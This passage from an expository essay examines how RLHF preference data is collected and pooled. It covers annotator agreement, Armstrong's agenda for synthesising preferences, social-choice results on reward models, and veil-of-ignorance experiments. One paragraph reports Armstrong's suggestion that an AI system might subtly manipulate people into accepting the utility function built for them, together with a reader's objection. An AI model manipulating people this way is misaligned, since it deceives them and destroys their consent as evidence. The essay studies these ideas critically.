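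Average agreement was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa score for more than two annotators, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. For the second group, agreement is a useful measure of quality, because a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. For the first group, agreement measures only how subjective the task is. Adding guidelines there would have raised the score by suppressing the differences of opinion that the question was meant to collect.

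Much preference data is probably closest to the third group. Its members were told to apply a standard but given too little guidance to do so, and they seem to have fallen back on their own views. Coyne makes the same complaint about InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. He suggests that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement in many RLHF projects. Some datasets have clearer instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their individual opinions and not an external rubric. That excludes the extension role, though it doesn't settle whether their answers are survey responses or votes.

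High agreement can mislead even where it is the right measure. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the same guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may still have been bad. On factual questions, agreement is good evidence only if annotators don't share misconceptions.

When annotators are meant to represent the public, developers often recruit them by demographic group, but this may not be enough. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Even a model that included combinations of traits explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest came from differences between the items being rated, but a pool with the right mix of ages and sexes could still have an unusual mix of opinions about harm.

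### Splitting annotation into dimensions

Coyne recommends that developers stop asking which answer is better overall and instead collect judgements on separate dimensions, choosing the annotators' role for each. He would treat style as a matter of extension, since a company may decide how its own product talks. He would use annotators as evidence about a fact when the question is whether a medication dose is correct, and as evidence about a community when it is whether repeating certain words from popular songs is offensive. He would give annotators the authority to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

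Some evidence supports splitting the overall score into separate ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall scores for AI outputs with annotators' reports of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. A developer who collects only the overall score will therefore miss many factual errors.

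It is less clear that annotators can keep the dimensions apart. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared workers who rated several criteria at once with workers who rated one at a time. The ratings given together varied less, which the researchers interpreted as a likely halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating. The workers were assessing reviews and profiles, not chatbots, but the result suggests collecting each dimension separately, which costs more. Some dimensions also overlap however carefully a developer asks. For example, how harmful the fasting plan is depends partly on whether its medical claims are true.

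Choosing the annotators' role can also prejudge the dispute. Coyne gives the election question to the public, even though he accepts that there is a fact about who won, because a refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Someone else could reasonably say that a chatbot should report a settled fact regardless of any vote. Likewise, people who think harm is objective will want experts to judge it, while people who think it depends on a community's values will want a representative sample. In practice the designers decide, so the public has authority only over the questions the designers give it.

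Coyne acknowledges another gap in his proposal: it doesn't settle how to weigh the dimensions against each other. Suppose answer A leads by two points on accuracy and answer B leads by one point on avoiding offence. With equal weights A wins by one point, but if offence counts three times as much, B wins by one. Even if experts judged accuracy and a perfect sample of the public judged offence, the result would still depend on who set the weights. Coyne replies that a single reward score already contains hidden weights, and that developers can ask whether the weights should come from designers, evidence or the public. He is right that his proposal reveals the problem rather than creating it. But somebody still has to decide who sets the weights, and that decision may matter more than how carefully each dimension is judged.

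### How much latitude annotators have

When developers ask for one overall choice, annotators do this weighing themselves, usually without recording how. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each choice as interpretation, because a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify when it should give way to free speech. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and illustrate it with a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, while one who mainly wants to reduce anxiety may prefer an answer that tells the user to relax.

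To measure this latitude, they borrowed 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". They had the language model GPT-4o read pairs of answers from two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, and judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. In about 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

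Where the principles agreed on an answer, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and in 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether the label concerned safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the principles had not guided the original annotation and counted as agreeing if just one favoured an answer and none opposed it. GPT-4o's readings of the principles may also be wrong, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its judgements are consistent with each other. In Coyne's terms, the human choices would be errors if annotators were extending the judgement of whoever wrote the principles, but if they were supplying evidence, a rate of 28.9% would be a reason to re-examine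 the principles.

To analyze conflicts between principles, Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a priority score, using the formula that reward models use to score answers. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low. That ranking is unsurprising in data about harm, but no principle won every conflict, so annotators were making exceptions that no written rule explains.

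The reward models learned these priorities fairly well, but the language models did not. Two reward models that the researchers trained ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. For the two language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, hardly different from the 69% and 39% before training. These were small models, and the researchers inferred their priorities from their choices between answers, which may not match how they write their own. Even so, selecting annotators carefully can't help much if the language model doesn't learn their priorities in the last stage of training.

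### Armstrong's way of sorting one person's preferences

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda that would take the weights for a person's preferences from that person. It describes how an AI system might construct a utility function for one person at one time. The function would score every possible outcome in a way that respects her preferences reasonably well. The agenda wasn't written for chatbots or preference pairs.

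In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explained that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, because an observer must also assume how rational they are. For example, an annotator who picks a flattering but false answer may like flattery or may have missed the mistake. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a real case in which preference labels suggested that annotators wanted more detail, but their written reasons were about an open, non-dismissive tone.

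Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. A *partial preference* compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as seeing a film with or without a friend. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. To find more, he would ask short hypothetical questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind, because long questioning can create new preferences. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may no longer apply.

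He then sorts the partial preferences. *World preferences* are about how things should be, and by default he adds them together. *Identity preferences* are about the kind of person one wants to be. Wanting somebody to understand black holes is a world preference, and wanting to understand them oneself is an identity preference. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he combines them with a "smooth minimum", which stays close to the lowest score. For someone who wants to be both generous (G) and well read (R), a simple version with equal weights is

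S = (G·exp(−G) + R·exp(−R)) / (exp(−G) + exp(−R))

If one life scores 10 for generosity and 0 for reading, and another scores 4 on each, adding the scores ranks the first life higher, by 10 to 8. The smooth minimum is less than 0.001 for the first life and 4 for the second, so a person who uses it to choose doesn't have to give up reading altogether.

*Meta-preferences* are preferences about one's own preferences, and they raise or lower the weights of those preferences. The homeowner asked about property tax might give a weight of 3 to keeping her 600 dollars and 2 to helping the poorest. If she also wishes she were less selfish, and this wish halves the first weight to 1.5, helping the poorest now has the larger weight. A weak meta-preference needn't overrule a strong preference. Each meta-preference may apply only to preferences below it in an ordering, which avoids most circularity. Some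 may also change how preferences are combined.

### Selfishness, morality and belonging

Armstrong considered separating selfish from altruistic preferences, and moral from non-moral ones, but built in neither division. Any built-in division imposes an assumption of the designer's, and he wanted people's own meta-preferences to draw such distinctions where they care about them. He did build in a division between world and identity preferences, because he thought that confusing them would do too much damage. Since the result depends on the person's own values, a bigot's utility function will still be bigoted, although the procedure should correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes.

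Armstrong deals with malice only when combining different people's preferences. Adding everyone's utilities might give a majority too much power, so *Combining individual preference utility functions* suggests two alternatives. One removes all preferences about other people, much as Dworkin proposed, including the wish that others be free from oppression. The other removes only preferences for other people's suffering. Armstrong thinks a majority might accept this second rule, since people tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling others. But he admits that it is hard to define, because wanting higher status for oneself, for instance, is difficult to separate from wanting lower status for others.

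Armstrong distinguishes identity preferences from tribal belonging, which he treats as a desire to remain part of a group. Wanting to be honest is an identity preference whether or not one's friends value honesty. He regards the opinions a group expects as a means of remaining in it. On this view, the homeowner's neighbour who opposes every new tax out of party loyalty mainly wants to stay in good standing with the party. An AI system could help him do that without treating the tax as bad in itself.

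This helps separate loyalty from conviction, but it covers only part of people's feelings about their group. Someone may want her group to prosper at others' expense even if nobody will ever know and her membership is safe. That counts as an ordinary world preference in Armstrong's scheme, which removes it only if it amounts to wanting others to suffer.

### Objections to the agenda

One reader on the online forums where Armstrong published the agenda objected that there are no "actual preferences" to recover. People are collections of atoms, the reader argued, and have preferences only according to some model of them, so once a designer has chosen the model and the procedure, there is nothing left to check the result against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was why he wrote of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. He would say that people have no *consistent* preferences,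 and that the AI system should look for a good approximation. His concession also means that a developer of reward models can't defend a method of sorting preferences simply by saying that it finds what people really want.

A second reader valued conscious experiences but did not know how to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference to new cases. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but thought the difficulty lay in connecting mental concepts to the world rather than in combining preferences. He later discussed this kind of problem, how to extend concepts to unfamiliar situations, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

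The reader also pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that if there are moral truths, the procedure might make the wrong values permanent. Armstrong replied that when someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. On moral truths, he said he would defer to a compelling argument for a particular moral theory, but didn't expect to find one. The first reply weakens his claim to take the weights from the person herself, since somebody else must decide which of her meta-preferences are terrible.

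*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts, since machine learning has usually done better with large models and few built-in rules. It also questions whether people are reliable guides to how their own preferences should be combined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more general problem that some values may be incommensurable, in which case no weights in a utility function could correctly trade one against another.

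People may also reject the result just because a machine presents it to them. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing the utility function and then, if it seemed safe, perhaps letting the AI system subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A reader answered that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more. Manipulation would also mean that a person's later agreement could no longer show that the synthesis had been right.

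A developer could try just one part of the scheme, asking annotators which of their own preferences they would rather an AI system didn't learn. Someone who enjoys flattering answers might say she wishes she didn't, and the developer could then, with her consent, give less weight to her choices of flattering answers. This works only if those choices reflect a preference, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that many annotation responses don't.

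## What mathematics shows about pooling different people's preferences

Most developers pool everyone's judgements without sorting them in any of these ways, and fit one score to each answer. This does little harm when annotators differ only through carelessness, but when they want different things, the training procedure settles their disagreement by a rule the developer may never have chosen. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, makes it possible to identify that rule.

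### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is an annotator's identity. Another is the instructions an annotator received, when a dataset mixes tasks. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for instance, combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

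Bradley–Terry training on preferences pooled from different people provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other answers.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B gets only 0.4 against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its score is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. C gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. A reward model fitted to these choices puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Its predictions are wrong for every pair:

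| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model's errors cancel out for each answer, which also explains the theorem. The model underestimates A by 18 points against B and overestimates it by 18 points against C, so A's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The same holds for B and C. The totals must match when the loss is at its minimum, because if an answer's predicted and actual totals differed, a small change to its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score.

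*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern with five people choosing colours. Three of them put blue first, yet red gets the highest score, which the paper calls counterintuitive. But B is a defensible compromise in the example above, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, notes that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland ones.

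Filtering the same judgements changes the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce several people's judgements of a pair to one majority label before training. Here the majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so the model would rank A first. If the developer instead keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees, only B over C remains. The model is then trained on none of the annotators' judgements of A, which 60% of them like best and 40% like least, and will score A only by its resemblance to answers elsewhere in the data.

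B's lead also depends on which answers the developer chose to compare. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. B also loses its lead if the dataset contains four near-identical versions of A and annotators choose evenly among them. Each version of A then scores 2.7 and B scores 2.6. Language models often give the same answer in different words, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, though the developer must then decide what counts as similar.

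### Averages that choices can't reveal

Whether A or B is better for people depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose the 60% get 1 point of benefit from A, 0.9 from B and nothing from C, while the 40% get 1 from B, 0.5 from C and nothing from A. B's average benefit is higher, at 0.94 to A's 0.6. If the 60% get only 0.1 from B, A is ahead by 0.6 to 0.46. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

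The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. If reading about the grants lowers the score by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten for the other 20%, including the information adds 1.2 points on average, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons.

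They also proved that the fitted order matches the order of average benefit if hidden context disturbs people's judgements of every answer in the same random way. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. It fails when a group objects to one particular answer, and it also fails for the students who need the grants.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%. The method suits these data because a wide range usually means that a reply is helpful but harmful. But on a question about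 property tax, it would also lower the score of any answer that people disagree about.

### Majorities and unanimity

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests standard reward learning against two requirements from social choice theory. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the scores follow that ranking. The scores in the A/B/C example violate the second requirement, because majorities rank A first and the scores do not. They satisfy unanimity, as Borda count scores always do.

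But the Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score at all. A real reward model has to judge answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that Bradley–Terry training and a wide class of similar methods can then violate even unanimity. Four answers with two features are enough to show how:

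| Answer | Detail | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and like courtesy even more, so they rank four answers P, Q, S, R from best to worst. The other 40% dislike detail but also like courtesy, and rank them S, R, Q, P. Everyone prefers S to R. Training a reward model on all six pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.20 and courtesy a weight of about 0.10. The model scores R above S because S's missing detail lowers its score more than its extra courtesy raises it. The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, whose answers differ a lot, so those pairs largely determine the weights. S and R are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly affects the loss.

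No annotator would notice a difference of 0.001, and large groups are rarely unanimous. Halpern and colleagues defend the requirement as a minimum that every standard voting rule meets. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed, while developers often train them together with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a more complicated formula or a small neural network. Their proofs use a set of answers chosen to make a model of a given size fail, so they don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

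Hollender and Kraiczy also found that choosing the comparisons differently can help. When the reward model is a weighted sum of features, training respects unanimity under suitable assumptions if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No real dataset meets this condition, and majority consistency can fail even when it is met. Still, the result suggests that a developer who cares about courtesy should collect pairs that differ clearly in courtesy and little else.

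Another approach is to change the training method. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements if a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026) drop that condition and allow a small correction to each answer's score. These corrections don't carry over to new answers, so they also developed a method that reduces the violations that remain without them. On a dataset of real preferences, it produced 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training with the same features.

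The majority result depends on how many people label each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. But one evaluator's label can't show what most people would have chosen.

### One reward for several groups

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators belong to a group in which 90% prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 20 belong to a group in which 10% do. In the pooled data, 74% prefer A. A reward model that fits this figure is off by 16 percentage points for the larger group and 64 for the smaller one. With two groups, each group's error equals the other group's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the two groups' preference rates.

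*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds an "impossibility result" on this idea. It gives a minimum for how much worse a model trained on the pooled reward serves a group than a model trained for that group alone. The minimum grows as the group's preferences get further from those of the other groups, and as the other groups' share of the data increases. The proof shows that groups that choose differently need different reward functions, and that these lead to different trained models because of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

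As stated, the bound can't hold for every group when there are more than two. If three groups are the same size and 30%, 50% and 70% of their members, respectively, prefer A, the pooled figure is 50%. The middle group then gets exactly the reward it would have chosen, although the formula assigns it a loss. The result is safer as a claim about two opposed groups, or about a group at one extreme.

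The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups by their choices. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, a simulated majority of 80% wanted positive film reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. So the "impossibility" applies to the pooled reward, and a single language model can sometimes satisfy both groups.

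The two groups' wishes were compatible, which helped. If one group wants an answer that insults another, helping the worst-off group may mean helping the hostile one. It is also unclear which group is worst off, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores could stop the algorithm from ever treating that group as worst off. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a way to compare benefits between groups, and preference pairs can't provide one.

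### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit pooling preferences can lose. They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a model could have provided to the average benefit the trained model provides. A distortion of 1 means that the trained model always provides the highest possible average benefit, and a distortion of 2 means that it may provide only half of that.

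Each person in their analysis follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own benefits multiplied by a number β that measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. Between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0, a person picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

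(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. More consistent choices make the worst case worse, because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population whose combined choices look random. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time because the difference in benefit is small for them. Overall, the special answer wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average benefit is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly choose one of the others, and people will get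 40% of the benefit they could have had.

For RLHF without a penalty for drift, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 for β = 5. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. Training fits the scores to those comparisons, so the scores can be wrong for the answers that the model is able to give. This supports Lambert's advice to compare answers from the model being trained, but Gölz and colleagues did not determine how large RLHF's distortion is when developers follow it.

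Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use a reward model, achieves the best possible bound with or without the penalty. It looks for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any alternative the penalty allows. In the A/B/C example it would always give A, even when B has the higher average benefit, so the best worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure the best result in every case. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it varies its answer instead of always giving the same one.

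The bound applies to a model that treats all users alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves the same bound for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. The model must know which groups a user belongs to and be allowed to answer accordingly. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion can approach 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The guarantee doesn't cover groups left off the list, and a developer may have good reasons not to give different groups different answers about vaccines or elections.

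Developers can also ask each annotator for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong supporters of each, since both produce a 50–50 result. Asking each person the same question twice, some time apart, reveals the difference, because indifferent people often change their answer and strong supporters rarely do. Under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how the different types of preference are distributed. This is a reason to record which judgements came from the same annotator, even if the reward model never uses annotators' identities.

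### Choices don't reveal motives

Suppose the homeowner asked about property tax gives the answer that opposes the tax a score two points higher than the answer that helps the poorest. That gap could come entirely from self-interest, or from four points of self-interest minus two points of conscience. Bradley–Terry training can recover only the two-point gap. A developer could learn more by changing the comparison, for example by cutting what the tax would cost her from 600 dollars to 60. If she then switches to the answer that helps the poorest, money was probably part of her reason, provided that her moral view of the tax doesn't also depend on its size.

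Armstrong's research agenda started from a more general result, which he and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They explain behaviour using a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions. Suppose an annotator always picks the more flattering reply. She may want flattery and choose well, hate flattery and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing in particular and pick flattering replies by reflex. All three explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more choices can't show which is right.

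Armstrong and Mindermann showed that picking the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't reveal what they want. The reflex explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, and the perverse one only adds a minus sign to both the reward and the planner. An accurate account of a person's wants and biases is probably longer than either. Bradley–Terry training avoids the problem by assuming a planner in which people tend to choose what they want and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That assumption is often reasonable, but the choices themselves can't confirm it. Other evidence, such as people's stated reasons, can make some explanations more plausible, though interpreting it also requires assumptions.

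Even if annotators are rational, the reward inferred from their preferences depends on what we assume they are comparing. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the stretch with less regret, which is how far it falls short of the best that was possible from the same starting point.

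Suppose a tutor can give a pupil either the solution or a hint. The solution is worth two points now and leaves at most one more to gain, while the hint is worth nothing now but makes five points possible later. The best possible total is five, so giving the solution has a regret of two and giving the hint has a regret of zero. An annotator who follows the regret model therefore chooses the hint 88% of the time. A developer who uses the standard model would infer from these choices that the hint itself is worth two points more than the solution, when it is worth two points less.

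In a driving game, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than collected reward did. They also proved that unlimited data from people who follow the regret model would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. The proof assumes that annotators know what the best behaviour is, which is hard to know when judging a reply in the middle of a long conversation.

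### Annotators who misreport

So far we have assumed that annotators report their preferences honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives them a reason not to. In the A/B/C example, the 60% who like A best can make it win by claiming to prefer C to B. B's score then falls from 1.4 to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. A still wins if just over a third of this group misreports.

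The other 40% can respond by also claiming to prefer C to B, because they prefer C to A. C's score is then 1.4, A's is 1.2 and B's is 0.4. The reward model ranks C first, although every annotator actually prefers B to C.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. But their theorem only shows that opportunities for misreporting exist. To exploit one, annotators need to know roughly what others prefer and have enough influence to change the result. A contractor who judges a few hundred of a million pairs has little such knowledge or influence. An organised group of users who all click on replies that favour their cause is a more realistic worry.

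### Paying for careful work

Annotators probably shirk more often than they scheme. Suppose careful reading costs an annotator the equivalent of five cents per comparison and raises her chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%. If one comparison in ten is a hidden test with a known answer, the bonus for passing a test must be at least 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.3) dollars, or about $1.67, to make careful reading worthwhile. More frequent tests allow a smaller bonus. The calculation assumes that she can't recognise the tests and cares only about her average earnings. The method also requires questions with known answers, which don't exist for matters of taste or morality.

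Without known answers, a developer might pay annotators for agreeing with each other. Two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons. But if both always click on the first answer, they agree every time and earn more for no work. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment rule that removes this incentive. It pays annotators for agreeing on the same comparison, then subtracts the rate at which their answers match on *different* comparisons. Annotators who always click on the first answer match just as often on different comparisons, so they earn nothing. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, careful annotators match on different comparisons only half the time, so at a dollar per match they earn an average of 18 cents per comparison.

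The rule assumes that there is a correct answer which careful people tend to find. On a moral question, an annotator who holds the opposite view to most others and reports it honestly would agree with them on only 32% of comparisons and lose 18 cents on the dollar. She could earn money by guessing what the majority will say instead. Paying for agreement can therefore improve judgements of fact, but when annotators are supposed to report their own values, it gives those in the minority a financial reason to hide theirs.

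## Experiments on how people give preferences

An experimenter can learn about people's motives, which choices alone don't reveal, by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether their choices change. For example, if people want an AI system to help the worst-off only when they are among the worst-off themselves, self-interest is probably part of their reason.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

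Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game about harvesting trees in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They ran five online studies in the United Kingdom with 2,508 participants and analysed the 2,101 who understood the rules. Each participant played in a group of four, in which the other three players were computer programs. The four fields ranged from very sparse to very dense, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus.

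Each participant then chose one of two rules for an AI assistant. The assistant would either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many as possible, which meant helping players whose fields were already dense. A control group knew their own fields when they chose, while the others chose "behind the veil" and learned their fields afterwards.

Suppose the assistant can add six trees to each of the two sparsest fields, which helps the worst-off, or 12 to each of the two densest, which maximises the total. A player who knows she has a sparse field gains six trees from the first option and none from the second. Behind the veil of ignorance, she is equally likely to get any of the four fields, so she gains three trees on average from the first option and six from the second. Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the total, whereas Rawls predicted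 that they would protect the worst-off.

Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls expected. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a Google DeepMind announcement of the research, describes a chart in which almost 75% of them did so. For the control group, the description gives both "almost 0.25" and a bar about half as high as the other, which can't both be right. Weidinger and colleagues report that in the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, which fits the lower figure for the control group.

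That study had only 239 recruits. Two later studies, each with about 890, gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. A ratio of 2.6 is equivalent to a rise from 54% to 75%, which is still a large effect for withholding one piece of information.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants could judge the rules only from bar charts of the harvests. The veil then had no clear effect (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five). Gabriel and McKee overstated the result when they wrote that the pattern held in all five studies. With 196 people in the analysis, the fifth study was too small to rule out an effect. But it suggests that the veil works partly by prompting moral reasoning, and that people need a verbal description of the rules to reason that way.

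After the harvest, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their rule. People behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often in four of the five studies. In the first study, such mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. The 51.2% figure probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because someone who has just chosen to help disadvantaged players will naturally call that choice fair. One participant, not knowing which field to expect, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This participant seems to have used fairness as a tiebreaker because self-interest gave no clear answer.

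The results of the fourth study are also hard to explain by moral motives alone. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the other players were bots, which don't benefit from fairness. The veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off, with an odds ratio of 4.5. They may have followed a habit of fairness, or protected themselves in case they got a bad field.

### Whether the choices held

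The researchers then assigned each participant a field at random for a further, hypothetical round and asked which rule they would choose now. Some people who had benefited from the rule of helping the worst-off now had a dense field and would lose out under it. In the second study, 66% of these people kept to the rule if they had first chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control group.

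All of these people had given the same answer at first, so their preference labels would have been identical. Changing their position revealed that many had different reasons. But the veil did not make every choice more stable. Among people who had chosen to maximise and now had a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their rule.

The second round paid nothing, so participants lost no money by being consistent. The two groups also differed from the start, because control participants with sparse fields had a selfish reason to choose the rule. The result is therefore good evidence that the control group's choices were more self-interested, but weaker evidence that the veil changed anyone's convictions.

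No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later work concerns self-driving cars. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) reviews a dispute about how to set up the veil. In a 2019 experiment, participants had a one-in-ten chance of being a car's passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. Critics pointed out that sacrificing the passenger was then also the selfish choice. When the critics made the odds of being each person equal, the veil still increased support for saving the greater number. In their own experiments, Bruno and colleagues found that the veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information.

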